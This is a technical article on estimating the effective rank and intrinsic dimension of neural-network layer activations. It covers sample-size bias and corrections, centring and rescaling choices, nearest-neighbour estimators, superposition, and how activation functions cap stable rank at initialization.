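Under this rule, the bias depends on the layer's true dimensionality rather than its width. With 512 rows, a layer with a true participation ratio of 10 is estimated at 9.8, and one with a true ratio of 400 at 225. A small sample shrinks the differences between layers and can make two activation functions look more alike than they are. It also distorts comparisons across widths. With 512 rows, fully used layers of 256 and 1,024 units are estimated at about 171 and 341, a ratio of two instead of four.

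The rule assumes that the rows have similar lengths. If they don't, Chun and colleagues show that N must be multiplied by the effective fraction of rows with large activations. For example, if a tenth of the rows are equally long and the rest are close to zero, 5,120 rows count as 512.

Gulcehre and colleagues used 512 rows for all of their measurements. Their layers had 64 units on bsuite, a set of small test tasks, 256 on the 3D environment DeepMind Lab and 512 on Atari games, so the number of rows per unit fell from eight to one. On 512 rows, 512 independent Gaussian units with equal variance have a threshold effective rank at 99%, the measure they used, of about 459, below the 507 that equal singular values give. Sample size therefore can't explain a collapse in rank to 20, but differences among values in the hundreds are much less reliable.

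Repeating the calculation on a random half of the rows shows whether the sample is large enough. Under the rule above, if the participation ratio falls by about 5%, the full-sample estimate is also about 5% too low. Reaching that accuracy takes about 19 times as many rows as the true participation ratio.

### Correcting for sample size and noise

When inputs are scarce, a correction can compensate for the missing rows. The correction by Chun and colleagues writes the participation ratio, without centring, as the average of |xᵢ|²|xⱼ|² over all pairs of rows, divided by the average of (xᵢ·xⱼ)² over the same pairs. Both averages include each row paired with itself, which causes the bias.

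In the Gaussian example, (xᵢ·xⱼ)² averages 512 for two different rows but about 263,000 for a row paired with itself. With 512 rows, only one pair in 512 is a self-pair, but the self-pairs raise the denominator from 512 to about 1,025, while the numerator stays at about 262,000. Leaving out the self-pairs gives 262,144/512, or 512.

Centring complicates the correction because the mean is also estimated from the sample. The full correction averages over groups of up to four different rows, so it needs at least four rows. Its numerator and denominator are each unbiased, but their ratio is still slightly biased. Its computing time grows with matrix size at the same rate as the ordinary estimate's. Chun and colleagues provide code that can correct for sampled rows, sampled units or both. A layer in which every unit is recorded needs only the row correction.

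They tested the method on artificial data with a true dimensionality of 50. They first varied the number of inputs with the number of units fixed at 100, then varied the number of units with the number of inputs fixed at 200. The corrected estimate stayed close to 50 over wide ranges, with a slight bias at the smallest sizes. By their rule, the uncorrected estimate would be about 29 for 200 inputs and 100 units.

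Nobody knows the true value for real data, so their tests there could only check whether the estimate stayed constant as the sample shrank. On four sets of brain recordings from mice, macaques and humans, the corrected estimate changed least. They then recorded activations from Llama 3, a language model with 4,096 units per layer, at the last token of up to 483 sentences in nine languages. Correcting for rows alone worked as well as the full correction, while correcting for units alone was as poor as no correction. With a tenth of the sentences, the uncorrected estimate was far too low at every layer. It still rose towards the middle layers and fell after them, but missed finer differences between layers.

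Noise usually has the opposite effect and raises the participation ratio. For example, if a layer of 512 units has variance 1 in each of ten directions and none in the others, adding noise with variance 0.01 in every direction raises its participation ratio from 10 to 22. A trained network normally gives the same output for the same input, but noise can come from random changes to the images or from dropout, a training technique that switches off random units.

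To remove the noise, Chun and colleagues record the same inputs twice and multiply activations from one recording by activations from the other, instead of multiplying activations within a single recording. This averages out noise that is independent between the recordings, but not noise common to both. Running a deterministic network twice therefore doesn't remove its rounding errors, which are the same in both runs.

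*Through the Looking Glass* (Oskin, 2026) studies how individual parts of a transformer contribute to its predictions and uses a related remedy. To measure how a layer represents each token, Oskin places the token at a fixed position in many texts and averages the results. Each row of the matrix is one of these averages and contains some error because the number of texts is limited. This error adds a similar amount of variance in every direction, which raises the participation ratio, but it also spreads the estimated eigenvalues further apart than the true ones, which lowers it.

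Oskin splits the texts into two halves and computes the averages separately for each half. If S holds the true averages and E₁ and E₂ the errors, the two tables are S + E₁ and S + E₂. An ordinary covariance matrix of the first table contains E₁ᵀE₁, which is never negative and so can't cancel. The cross-covariance between the tables contains E₁ᵀE₂, which averages to zero. Oskin averages this matrix with its transpose to make it symmetric, then takes the participation ratio. Both halves describe the same tokens, so the split removes the error in each row but doesn't correct for having too few tokens.

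### Centring and rescaling

Subtracting each unit's mean activation (centring) is the default for estimating how far activations spread, especially in ReLU layers, where a large singular value caused by nonzero means can otherwise dominate the result. The means should come from the whole sample, because centring each batch separately removes real differences between batch means. With N samples and D units, centring lowers the maximum rank from min(N, D) to min(N − 1, D).

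Centring usually means subtracting each unit's mean over the inputs, but it is also possible to subtract each input's mean over the units. Chun and colleagues call the dimensionality measured the first way the task dimensionality and the second way the neuron dimensionality, and the two generally differ. Layer normalization, a standard step in transformers, subtracts the mean over the units, so its outputs still need centring over the inputs.

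Dividing each centred unit by its standard deviation gives every unit the same variance, which is equivalent to using the correlation matrix. This can change the effective rank a lot. In the earlier example of 101 uncorrelated units, where one unit's outputs are ten times as large as the rest, rescaling raises the entropy effective rank on squared values from 20 to 101. The unscaled value describes the activations as the next layer receives them, while the rescaled value describes how correlated the units are. The choice matters most when a few units have very large outputs, as happens in some transformers.

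Rescaling also gives rarely active units too much weight. After rescaling, a ReLU unit that fires on one input in 5,000 has the same variance as a unit that fires on half of the inputs. A hundred such rare units, each firing on a different input, add almost a hundred dimensions. A dead unit has a standard deviation of zero, so rescaling it causes a division by zero unless the code excludes it. It is therefore better to leave the units unscaled by default and report the rescaled version as a second result.

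Arcos-Holzinger and colleagues report two versions of effective rank side by side, RankMe and their own standardized measure, which shows how much the processing matters. The two versions differ in several settings, so identifying which one causes a difference in the results requires computing versions that change only some of these settings.

### Numerical settings

Large networks often run in bfloat16, a 16-bit number format that rounds each value by up to about 0.4%. This rounding is a problem for units with a large mean. Between 64 and 128, bfloat16 can store only multiples of 0.5, so a unit with a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of 1 takes only a handful of distinct values. Converting to a more precise format afterwards does not recover the lost information. The safest approach is to run the network in 32-bit precision when recording and to do the centring and all later calculations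 in 64-bit precision.

For very large samples, adding up the covariance matrix batch by batch and computing its eigenvalues saves memory. The square roots of the eigenvalues are proportional to the singular values. In 32-bit arithmetic, this method loses singular values smaller than about 1/3,000 of the largest. The loss hardly affects measures based on squared singular values, but it can affect the unsquared entropy formula and the threshold effective rank.

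Code must also handle singular values of zero, because the logarithm of zero is undefined. The simplest solution is to skip them, since p ln p approaches zero as p does. The published RankMe code instead adds 0.0000001 to every share after dividing by the total and does not rescale the shares to sum to 1, as Arcos-Holzinger and colleagues point out. The effect is small. With 4,096 singular values, only one of them nonzero, the result is 1.007 instead of 1. With 4,096 equal values, it is about 4,108, which is more than the number of dimensions.

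A layer whose units are all dead has no meaningful entropy effective rank, because every singular value is zero. The code published by Gulcehre and colleagues returns 1 for such a layer, as it does for a layer with one active direction. They note that performance was poor when the rank fell to 1 and that all the ReLU units were dead by then. Checking the total variance distinguishes a dead layer from one with a single active direction.

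### A default procedure

The following pseudocode computes the entropy effective rank on squared values and the participation ratio. It is meant for measuring how many dimensions a layer's activations occupy.

```
inputs = fixed random sample of held-out data
         # same sample for every model and checkpoint
         # text: few, widely spaced tokens per document
         # aim for N >= 10 * D
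turn off dropout and random augmentation

A = post-activation outputs of the layer   # N rows, D columns
remove rows for padding and special tokens
A = convert A to 64-bit
A = A - column_means(A)                    # centre, do not rescale

s = singular_values(A)
total = sum(s^2)
if total is 0: report "constant layer" and stop

q = s^2 / total
q = q without its zeros
entropy_rank        = exp(-sum(q * log(q)))
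participation_ratio = 1 / sum(q^2)

repeat on a random half of the rows
if either result falls by more than 5%:
    add rows, or use the corrected participation ratio
save s, N, D and every setting above
```

If the rows are independent and have similar lengths, using ten rows per unit keeps the underestimate of the participation ratio below about 10%, even when the layer uses all its dimensions. A layer with 4,096 units needs about 41,000 rows, which take up 1.3 gigabytes in 64-bit precision. If fewer inputs are available, the row correction by Chun and colleagues is the best substitute for the participation ratio, but it does not apply to the entropy formula.

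### What a paper needs to report

Published protocols differ in almost every setting.

| Study | Rows | Centred | Rescaled | Measure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gulcehre and colleagues | 512 inputs | no | no | threshold effective rank, 99%, unsquared values |
| Arcos-Holzinger and colleagues, RankMe | one average per video | no | no | entropy effective rank, unsquared values, with added constant |
| Arcos-Holzinger and colleagues, second version | one average per video | yes | yes | entropy effective rank, squared values |
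| Haggi-Mani and Rish | 4,096 tokens from 64 sequences | no step given | no step given | entropy effective rank, unsquared values |
| Chun and colleagues, Llama 3 | last token of up to 483 sentences | yes | no | participation ratio, corrected for sample size |

None of these numbers is directly comparable with another. To make a result reproducible, a paper needs to state:

- the layer and its width, and whether the values come from before or after the activation function or from the residual stream
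- the dataset, whether the network trained on it, and how the researchers chose the inputs
- whether a row is a token, an average or a last token, and how they treated padding and special tokens
- the number of rows and the number of separate sequences or documents behind them
- whether they centred or rescaled the units, and what they did with dead ones
- the formula, whether it squares the singular values, and any threshold or added constant
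- the numerical precision of the network and of the calculation
- any correction for sample size or noise.

The result should also be reported with a measure of its variation. Chun and colleagues repeated their Llama 3 measurements on 50 random draws of sentences and reported the standard deviation. This measures the uncertainty from the choice of inputs, but a claim about an architecture or an activation function also requires several training runs. Oskin trained the same transformer eight times, changing only the initial weights and the order of the data. The participation ratio of the early layers was between 98 and 107 in the five runs that trained successfully and between 30 and 46 in the other three.

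## What effective rank captures about dimensionality and what it misses

Effective rank describes how evenly the variance of a layer's activations is spread over perpendicular linear directions. An effective rank of 40, computed from centred activations and squared singular values, means that the variance is about as spread out as if 40 directions shared it equally, though more than 40 directions may hold some of it. In *Estimating Dimensionality of Neural Representations from Finite Samples*, Chun and colleagues cite earlier work showing that if a layer has a participation ratio of 40, its 40 strongest directions typically explain 70 to 80% of the variance.

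"The number of dimensions a layer uses" can also mean the number of independent quantities the activations depend on, the number of features the layer stores, or the number of directions that affect the network's output. Any of these can differ greatly from the effective rank.

### Curved data

Intrinsic dimension is the smallest number of coordinates that can describe a set of points without losing information. Points spread evenly around a circle have an intrinsic dimension of 1, because the angle alone determines each point's position. But the points extend equally along two perpendicular axes, so their effective rank is 2.

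Effective rank can be much higher than intrinsic dimension when a layer's outputs lie on a curve that bends through many dimensions. Suppose the 256 units of a layer output cos t, sin t, cos 2t, sin 2t and so on up to cos 128t and sin 128t, where the input t is spread evenly between 0 and 2π. Every unit has variance ½ and no two units are correlated, so all 256 singular values are equal and the effective rank is 256. The intrinsic dimension is still 1, because t determines every output.

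Both numbers are correct. The next layer starts by computing weighted sums, and with these 256 units as input it can isolate any one of the waves, which it couldn't do if the layer output only t. Linear dimension therefore describes what the next layer can extract directly, while intrinsic dimension counts the independent quantities that produced the activations.

Estimators of intrinsic dimension usually compare distances between neighbouring points. Facco, d'Errico and colleagues (2017), in *Estimating the intrinsic dimension of datasets by a minimal neighborhood information*, introduced the TwoNN estimator, which uses only each point's two nearest neighbours. If the points are spread evenly at this scale, the nearest neighbour is equally likely to be anywhere in the ball whose radius is the distance to the second neighbour. In d dimensions, a ball of half that radius has (½)^d of the volume,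 so the second neighbour is more than twice as far away as the first with probability (½)^d. This is 50% on a line, 25% on a surface and about 0.1% in ten dimensions.

The estimator works as follows:

1. For each point, find the distances r₁ and r₂ to its two nearest neighbours and compute μ = r₂/r₁.
2. Sort the values of μ. For each one, let F be the share of points with a ratio no larger than it.
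3. Discard the 10% of points with the largest ratios, which make the fit unstable.
4. Plot −ln(1 − F) against ln μ and fit a straight line through the origin. In theory 1 − F = μ^(−d), so the slope is the estimated dimension.

### Intrinsic dimension in real networks

Ansuini, Laio and colleagues (2019), in *Intrinsic dimension of data representations in deep neural networks*, applied TwoNN to image classifiers. In the last hidden layer of VGG-16, which has 4,096 units, they estimated an intrinsic dimension of about 18, while explaining 90% of the variance took about 200 principal components. They then generated Gaussian data with the same covariance as the layer. TwoNN gave a far higher estimate for these data, and it kept growing with the sample size. Because the two datasets have the same covariance, effective rank computed on centred data can't distinguish them.

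In the same study, the number of principal components followed a similar pattern across the layers of trained and randomly initialized networks. The TwoNN estimate was nearly flat in the random network, but in the trained one it rose in the early layers and fell in the later ones.

Language models show an even wider gap. In *Geometric Signatures of Compositionality Across a Language Model's Lifetime*, Lee, Jiralerspong and colleagues (2024) measured last-token representations of 10,000 sequences in models of different sizes. The TwoNN estimate stayed around 10 regardless of layer width, while the number of principal components needed to explain 99% of the variance grew in proportion to width and was around 1,000 in the larger models. The 99% threshold may account for part of this difference because it includes many directions with little variance. *Latent Semantic Manifolds in Large Language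 Models* (2026) reports similarly low intrinsic dimensions, with peak TwoNN estimates of about 19 to 22 in six models with widths from 768 to 2,048.

But the rise in the early layers can't be a rise in true intrinsic dimension. In *Rethinking Intrinsic Dimension Estimation in Neural Representations*, Schulte and Rügamer (2026) point out that nearly all common network layers are Lipschitz, meaning they can't stretch the distance between two points by more than a fixed factor. The paper proves that such a layer can't raise the intrinsic dimension. For example, it can bend a line but can't turn it into a surface. Bending the line through new directions does, however, raise its effective rank.

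The true intrinsic dimension is uninformative for language models. A finite vocabulary and a limit on sequence length allow only finitely many inputs, and a finite set of points has dimension zero.

Schulte and Rügamer then found that, in three language models with 4,096 units per layer, the nearest-neighbour estimates rose and fell across the layers in much the same way as the entropy of the eigenvalues. This entropy is essentially the logarithm of the entropy effective rank on squared values. They conclude that the estimates mostly reflect how variance is distributed over linear directions, which is what effective rank measures.

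*Patnaik-Pearson intrinsic dimension for internal representations of neural networks* (Hadfield, 2026) shows that applying TwoNN to a Gaussian cloud leads to a dimension computed from the spectrum. The squared distance between two points in the cloud is a weighted sum of squared Gaussian variables, one per direction. The usual approximation replaces this sum with a scaled chi-squared variable of the same mean and variance, whose number of degrees of freedom equals the participation ratio.

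These findings are compatible with those of Lee and colleagues, because two measures can rise and fall together across the layers of one model and still respond differently to a change in width. But the findings mean that a TwoNN estimate is not an independent check on effective rank when comparing layers.

### How reliable the nearest-neighbour estimates are

TwoNN performs well on clean, low-dimensional data, but it can underestimate or overestimate dimension in other cases. Schulte and Rügamer show that it underestimates high dimensions, and by more as the true dimension grows. *Measuring the Symmetry--Data Exchange Rate* (2026) tested it on noisy spheres in a 32-dimensional space and found overestimates by factors of about 2 to 18. *IdEst* (2026) placed points at equal intervals along a helix, and the estimate grew without limit as points were added. With equal spacing, a point's two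 nearest neighbours are almost equally far away, so μ is close to 1, as it would be in very high-dimensional data. An estimator based on minimum spanning trees, the shortest networks connecting all the points, correctly approached 1.

| Data | Points | True dimension | TwoNN estimate | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hypercube | 2,500 | 14 | 13.9 | Facco and colleagues |
| Rolled-up sheet | 2,500 | 2 | 2.0 | Facco and colleagues |
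| Heavy-tailed cloud | 2,500 | 20 | 22.2 | Facco and colleagues |
| Noisy circle in 32 dimensions | 500 | 1 | 18.7 | *Measuring the Symmetry--Data Exchange Rate* |
| Evenly spaced helix | increasing | 1 | grows without limit | *IdEst* |

The estimate also depends on the scale at which the points are compared. Facco and colleagues took 50,000 points on a plane and added faint noise in 20 other directions. With about 1,000 of the points, TwoNN correctly estimated 2 dimensions. With more points, the nearest neighbours were so close that the noise made up much of the distance between them, and the estimate rose. They therefore recommend repeating the estimate on smaller and smaller subsamples and looking for a range of sample sizes where it stays constant.

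The estimated dimensionality also depends on the estimator. In one comparison in *A Universal Nearest-Neighbor Estimator for Intrinsic Dimensionality* (2026), methods gave values from 5.5 to 43.8 for 5,000 points. Chun and colleagues offer a participation ratio that is less sensitive to noise and gives more weight to points near a chosen location. A short arc of a circle is almost straight, so its participation ratio is close to 1, while the whole circle's is 2.

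### Superposition

A layer can store more features than it has dimensions (one per unit), which is called superposition. A feature here is a property of the input, such as the presence of a certain word, that the network represents as a direction in activation space. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) trained small networks to compress five features into two dimensions and reconstruct them. When the features were often active, the network represented the two most important ones in perpendicular directions and dropped the other three. When each feature was zero 90% of the time, the network kept all five and arranged their directions as a pentagon.

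If the stored features are independent and have equal variance, a network that stores two features along perpendicular directions has the same effective rank, 2, as one that stores five features along directions pointing to the corners of a regular pentagon. This is because the pentagon's five directions spread the variance evenly over the plane. No formula based on singular values can distinguish the two networks.

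The pentagon works because the features are rarely active together. Suppose one feature has the value 1 and the others are zero. Measuring the activation along each of the five directions gives 1 for the active feature, 0.31 for its two neighbours and −0.81 for the other two. Subtracting 0.31 and applying ReLU leaves 0.69 for the active feature and zero for the rest. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a review, describes this trade-off, in which the nonlinear step suppresses interference but also shrinks the true values. If several features are active at once, their contributions add up and the network may no longer separate them.

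Elhage and colleagues note that the number of almost perpendicular directions in a space can grow exponentially with the number of dimensions. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (2026) describes the typical case as one with far more features than units, and far more units than features active on any one input. Effective rank can't exceed the number of units, so it can't count the features in such a layer.

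If every feature has a single direction and there is no noise, the effective rank is a lower bound on the number of features. But the same paper notes that some features have a more complicated geometry. A feature laid out as a circle, for example, takes up two dimensions, so the effective rank can exceed the number of features.

Counting features requires a different tool from effective rank. In *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025) use a sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns to rebuild each activation vector from a few directions in a large learned set. They calculate each learned feature's share of the total activation, then take the exponential of the entropy of these shares to get an effective number of features. The formula is the same as for entropy effective rank, but applied to features instead of singular values. Dividing the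 effective number of features by the number of units gives the degree of superposition, and a value above 1 means there are more effective features than units.

In toy models, where the true features are known, this measure correlated at 0.94 with the actual degree of superposition. In a real network, the result depends on how well the autoencoder has recovered the features, and training the autoencoder takes far more work than computing singular values.

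### Variance and importance

A direction with little variance can determine the network's output. Suppose a layer has two uncorrelated units with variances of 100 and 0.01, and the next layer gives the first unit a weight of 0 and the second a weight of 100. The participation ratio is 1.0002 because the first unit has almost all the variance, but only the second unit affects the output.

Ansuini and colleagues created a similar situation with MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits. They changed the brightness of each image by a random amount, the same for every pixel, which stretched the data along one direction unrelated to the digit. The TwoNN estimate for the input images fell from about 13 to about 3. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, the added brightness accounts for more than 99.9% of the variance, so the participation ratio of the images falls to almost exactly 1. A network trained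 on these images still classified about 98% of them correctly.

Conversely, noise that contains no information about the input can raise effective rank. In the earlier example of a layer with ten active directions, such noise more than doubled the participation ratio, even though it was faint.

### Rescaling a unit without changing the network

Networks that compute the same function can have very different effective ranks. For any positive number c, ReLU satisfies max(0, cz) = c·max(0, z). Multiplying a unit's incoming weights and bias by c therefore multiplies its output by c, and dividing its outgoing weights by c leaves the network's output unchanged for every input. But one column of the activation matrix is now c times as large, which can change the effective rank.

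In the earlier layer of 101 uncorrelated units, one unit's outputs are ten times as large as the rest. If that unit is a ReLU, dividing its incoming weights and bias by ten and multiplying its outgoing weights by ten raises the layer's participation ratio from 4 to 101 without adding any dimensions or ability to the network.

When there is no activation function between the representation and the next weights, effective rank can vary even more without changing what the model computes. Elhage and colleagues point out that applying an invertible matrix M to a model's word embeddings and M⁻¹ to the weights that follow produces an identical model. M can make all the nonzero singular values equal or make one of them dominate, so the effective rank can be anything from just above 1 to the exact rank. The exact rank doesn't change, because an invertible matrix never maps a nonzero vector to zero.

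Tanh, sigmoid, GELU and SiLU do not allow this kind of rescaling, because multiplying their input by c does not multiply their output by c. A tanh unit's output also stays between −1 and 1, so its variance can't exceed 1, while a ReLU unit's variance has no upper limit. Differences in scale between units can therefore lower the effective rank of a ReLU layer much more easily than that of a tanh layer.

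Training constrains these scales. Weight decay, for instance, penalizes a ReLU unit least when its incoming and outgoing weights have equal sums of squares. Comparisons between networks trained in the same way are therefore more reliable than the example suggests. Dividing each unit's activations by their standard deviation removes the effect of rescaling ReLU units, but it gives rarely active units too much influence.

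Estimates of intrinsic dimension also change when coordinates are rescaled, even though the true intrinsic dimension does not. *How Deep Neural Networks Learn Compositional Data* (2023) notes that multiplying one coordinate by a large enough factor reduces the measured intrinsic dimension to one.

### Different layers with the same effective rank

Very different spectra can have the same effective rank. For example, a layer with one direction of variance 80 and a hundred directions of variance 1 has almost the same participation ratio as a layer with five equal directions. A second formula can distinguish these two layers, but it gives the same value for other pairs of spectra.

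Two representations can have the same spectrum but vary along different directions. Suppose a layer's activations vary equally along only its first ten units early in training, and along only ten other units later. The effective rank is 10 both times, so a constant effective rank during training doesn't show that the representation has stopped changing.

Comparing the k strongest directions at two checkpoints can reveal such changes within one network. With these directions as the columns of matrices V₁ and V₂, the sum of the squared entries of V₁ᵀV₂, divided by k, is 1 if the two sets span the same subspace and 0 if they are perpendicular. This doesn't work for two separately trained networks, because their units don't correspond to each other. Centred kernel alignment avoids that problem by comparing how two layers arrange the same inputs.

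### What to measure alongside effective rank

The full spectrum is the easiest thing to report alongside effective rank, since the singular values are already available. *Model Internal Sleuthing* (2025) plots how explained variance accumulates over the principal components of several language models and lists how many components are needed to reach 50%, 70% and 90%. Such a plot distinguishes five equally strong directions from one strong direction followed by many weak ones.

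An estimate of intrinsic dimension is useful if the question is about curvature. It should come with results for several subsample sizes and a test on artificial data of known dimension, with the same number of points and a similar amount of noise. *Measuring the Symmetry--Data Exchange Rate* ran such a test, found a mean error of more than 50%, and drew no conclusions from its intrinsic-dimension results.

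Researchers train a linear classifier, called a linear probe, on a frozen network's activations to test whether they contain particular information, such as the topic of a sentence. A probe can succeed using a direction with very little variance, especially if researchers rescale the units first. Its success shows only that the next layer could read the information, not that it does.

Removing directions tests whether the network depends on them. For example, one can replace each activation vector with the mean plus its projection onto the k strongest directions, run the rest of the network, and record the accuracy as k increases. If accuracy recovers fully at k = 12 in a layer with an effective rank of 70, the task needs far fewer directions than the effective rank suggests. If it recovers only at k = 200, some weak directions matter, and removing directions one at a time then shows which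 ones. A drop in accuracy should be interpreted with some caution, because removal can produce activations unlike any that occurred in training.

*Interpolation, extrapolation, and local generalization in common neural networks* (2022) uses a version of this test that allows for curvature. It passes the activations of a 128-unit layer through an autoencoder with a narrow middle layer, puts the reconstructed activations back into the network and measures the network's accuracy. The smallest middle-layer width that restores the original accuracy estimates how many dimensions the classifier needs.

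### The case for using effective rank anyway

Supporters of effective rank can accept these limits and still find it useful. Arcos-Holzinger and colleagues state that neither intrinsic dimension nor effective rank is the same as representation quality, and they found no geometric measure that consistently predicted performance. They argue for such measures because testing every layer on real tasks takes a lot of labelled data and computation, while effective rank needs only the activations. TwoNN is also fast and needs no labels, but its results are harder to interpret.

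Effective rank is also good at detecting severe collapse. Gowda and Mittal counted a run as successful if its training loss fell below 0.001. Only 0.9% of the runs that ended in an effectively one-dimensional state succeeded, compared with 83% of the runs whose stable rank fell to 1.5 or below and then recovered. Complete collapse is harmful because the next layer receives only one number per input if all activations lie exactly on a line. Near-complete collapse is harder to interpret because a large unit can obscure weak but useful directions, but a quick check of the standardized units rules that out.

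Above that level, the measure was much less informative. Runs whose stable rank stayed above 1.5 succeeded 35% of the time, while those whose stable rank stayed low without fully collapsing succeeded 41% of the time. After adjustment for architecture, optimizer and other settings, the low-rank runs instead had lower odds of success. An effective rank close to 1 is therefore a good reason to inspect a network, but a difference between 40 and 60 means little without one of the other tests.

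## How the activation function sets effective rank before training

Before training, an uncentred layer of 256 ReLU units has a stable rank of about 3, while a tanh layer of the same width has one of about 51. Both layers have the same kind of random weights, so the gap comes from the activation function. Almost all of the gap comes from the function's average output.

### The mean spike

A newly initialized network has random weights and usually zero biases. Each pre-activation sums many small random contributions, so pre-activations roughly follow a normal distribution, and standard initialization or normalization keeps their variance near 1. Let m be the average output of the activation function for a standard normal input, and s the average squared output. For N inputs and D units:

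1. The squared singular values of the activation matrix add up to the sum of its squared entries, which is about N·D·s.
2. Consider the direction that weights all units equally, given by the unit vector with every entry 1/√D. The average position of the inputs along it is √D·m.
3. The average of a set of squares is at least the square of the average. The squared extent of the cloud in this direction is therefore at least N·D·m², and the largest squared singular value can't be smaller.
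4. One direction thus holds at least a share c = m²/s of the squared total, and the stable rank is at most 1/c.

N and D cancel, so neither more data nor a wider layer raises the cap. For ReLU, m is 1/√(2π), or about 0.40, and s is ½, so c is 1/π and the cap is π. Everett computed the cap for five functions and compared it with the stable rank of untrained layers with 256 units, averaged over three random initializations.

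| Activation function | Share c | Cap on stable rank, 1/c | Measured stable rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Absolute value | 0.637 | 1.57 | 1.56 |
| ReLU | 0.318 | 3.14 | 3.09 |
| GELU | 0.187 | 5.35 | 5.16 |
| SiLU | 0.120 | 8.33 | 7.86 |
| tanh | 0 | none | 50.66 |

The measured values are slightly below the caps because the activations also vary along the spike's direction, which adds to the largest singular value. For sigmoid, the formula gives a cap of 1.17, lower than any cap in the table, even though sigmoid is a shifted and rescaled tanh.

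The caps for GELU and SiLU depend on the pre-activation variance, while those for ReLU and the absolute value don't. When the pre-activations have a standard deviation of 0.1 instead of 1, GELU is almost linear over their range, and its cap rises to about 160. When the pre-activations are very large, GELU behaves like ReLU, and its cap falls towards π.

Tanh's mean output is zero, so its stable rank has no cap below the width of 256. It still falls well short of 256 because random weights stretch some directions more than others. When 256 independent inputs feed 256 units through Gaussian weights, the largest eigenvalue of the pre-activation covariance is about four times the average. This follows from the Marchenko–Pastur law, which describes the eigenvalues of large random matrices. The pre-activations therefore have a stable rank of about 256/4 = 64, which tanh raises slightly, to about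 68. A limited sample lowers stable rank, and with 1,024 rows of data, for example, the value for the pre-activations falls to about 53. Everett's 50.66 is therefore about what random weights and a finite sample should produce. Unlike the capped values, it would grow in proportion to the width.

### What the theorems guarantee

The bound comes from *When do spectral gradient updates help in deep learning?* (Davis and Drusvyatskiy, 2025), which proves several versions of it under different assumptions. Davis and Drusvyatskiy wanted to explain why the Muon optimizer trains some layers faster than ordinary gradient descent.

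For a single ReLU layer with any weights, if the inputs are independent standard Gaussian vectors, the stable rank is at most slightly more than π, with a probability that approaches 1 exponentially fast as the number of inputs grows. A version for deeper ReLU layers allows any data and any earlier weights, as long as the layer's own weights are independent Gaussian numbers. The proof transposes the activation matrix, which doesn't change its singular values, so that the units replace the inputs as the random samples. This version applies to every hidden layer of a plain ReLU network at initialization, whatever the dataset. Similar bounds hold for the absolute value and for leaky ReLU, which has a small positive slope for negative z.

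A third theorem allows arbitrary weights in every layer, so it would also cover trained networks, but it requires Gaussian inputs and the activation function z². Its bound depends only on depth, but it exceeds 177,000 for one layer, which is more than the width of almost any real layer, and it grows doubly exponentially with depth. Davis and Drusvyatskiy never saw this growth in their experiments.

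They also analyze transformers with ReLU and Gaussian initial weights. At every depth, the post-activations inside the feed-forward blocks have a stable rank of at most 2π. The bound for the normalized residual stream is weaker and grows with the square of the layer number. At the embedding layer, the bound is a constant divided by the most common token's share of the text, so if that token makes up 5% of the text, the bound is 20 times that constant. If the network is wide enough for its depth, none of these bounds depends on its width or on the length of the text.

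These results all concern stable rank. Davis and Drusvyatskiy add that "effective rank", as an earlier paper used the term, is then of order log(d), where d is the dimension. That can hold for the entropy of the singular values but not for the entropy effective rank.

### An example with 512 units

Suppose a layer has 512 ReLU units with independent standard normal pre-activations, and the data are unlimited. Each unit has a mean of 0.399 and a variance of 0.341. The squared means add to 81.5, so the uncentred activation matrix has one direction with a mean square of 81.8 and 511 directions with 0.341 each. Centring removes the 81.5 and leaves 512 equal directions. Tanh units have a mean of zero, so they give 512 equal directions with or without centring.

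| Measure | ReLU, uncentred | ReLU, centred | tanh, either way |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable rank | 3.1 | 512 | 512 |
| Participation ratio | 9.7 | 512 | 512 |
| Entropy effective rank, squared values | 130 | 512 | 512 |
| Entropy effective rank, unsquared values | 486 | 512 | 512 |
| Threshold effective rank, 99%, unsquared values | 507 | 507 | 507 |

ReLU appears to use less than 1% of the layer when measured by stable rank, but as much as tanh when measured by threshold effective rank. The largest singular value makes up 32% of the sum of squared singular values but only 3% of the plain sum, so it has little effect on measures based on unsquared values. ReLU units vary as independently as tanh units do, so any lower score for ReLU in this layer comes from the choice of formula and from not centring the activations.

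The formulas' results differ more as the layer widens. The spike also caps the participation ratio at 1/c², which is 9.9 for ReLU, 29 for GELU and 69 for SiLU. The entropy effective rank on squared values has no such cap. For ReLU it grows roughly as D^0.68, so doubling the width multiplies it by about 1.6. Its logarithm, the entropy, grows in proportion to log D, which fits the remark by Davis and Drusvyatskiy.

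The threshold effective rank used in the reinforcement learning studies by Kumar, Gulcehre and their colleagues therefore detects mean spikes poorly. A growing mean alone is unlikely to reduce it from several hundred to 20, because the spike adds only one direction to the count and slightly enlarges the 1% of the total that the count leaves out.

### What remains after centring

For units to be exactly independent, their weight vectors must be perpendicular. Ordinary random weight vectors are only approximately perpendicular, so the pre-activations are slightly correlated. The activation function determines how much of that correlation reaches the next layer.

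Joudaki, Daneshmand and Bach (2023), in *On the impact of activation and normalization in obtaining isometric embeddings*, analyse this with the Hermite expansion. It writes an activation function as a constant a₀, a linear term a₁z, a quadratic term a₂(z² − 1)/√2 and so on, chosen so that the terms are uncorrelated when z is standard normal. The constant a₀ is the mean output, and the squares of the other coefficients add up to the variance. If two units have pre-activations with correlation ρ, the covariance of their outputs is

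a₁²ρ + a₂²ρ² + a₃²ρ³ + …

In a layer with 512 inputs and random weights, ρ is typically about 0.04, so ρ² and higher powers are nearly zero. Only the activation function's linear term passes on correlations, while its nonlinear part adds nearly independent variance to every unit. The centred spectrum is therefore flatter when the linear term contributes a smaller share of the variance.

This reverses the order of ReLU and tanh. The next table gives the formula's results for 512 units that receive 512 independent inputs through Gaussian weights, again with unlimited data.

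| Activation function | Linear share of variance | Participation ratio, centred |
|---|---|---|
| None (linear layer) | 100% | 256 |
| tanh | 93% | 274 |
| SiLU | 80% | 313 |
| ReLU | 73% | 333 |
| GELU | 72% | 336 |
| Absolute value | 0% | 510 |

Tanh now has the lowest value of the nonlinear functions because it is nearly linear around zero, where most pre-activations fall. In a layer as wide as Everett's, the same reasoning gives centred stable ranks of about 80 for ReLU and 68 for tanh. The uncentred measurements were 3.09 for ReLU and 50.66 for tanh.

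Larger initial weights make tanh units behave less linearly. In the extreme case, every unit outputs −1 or +1, the linear share falls to 64%, and the participation ratio rises to about 364. Saturation therefore doesn't lower effective rank at initialization, as long as each unit saturates at both ends of its range.

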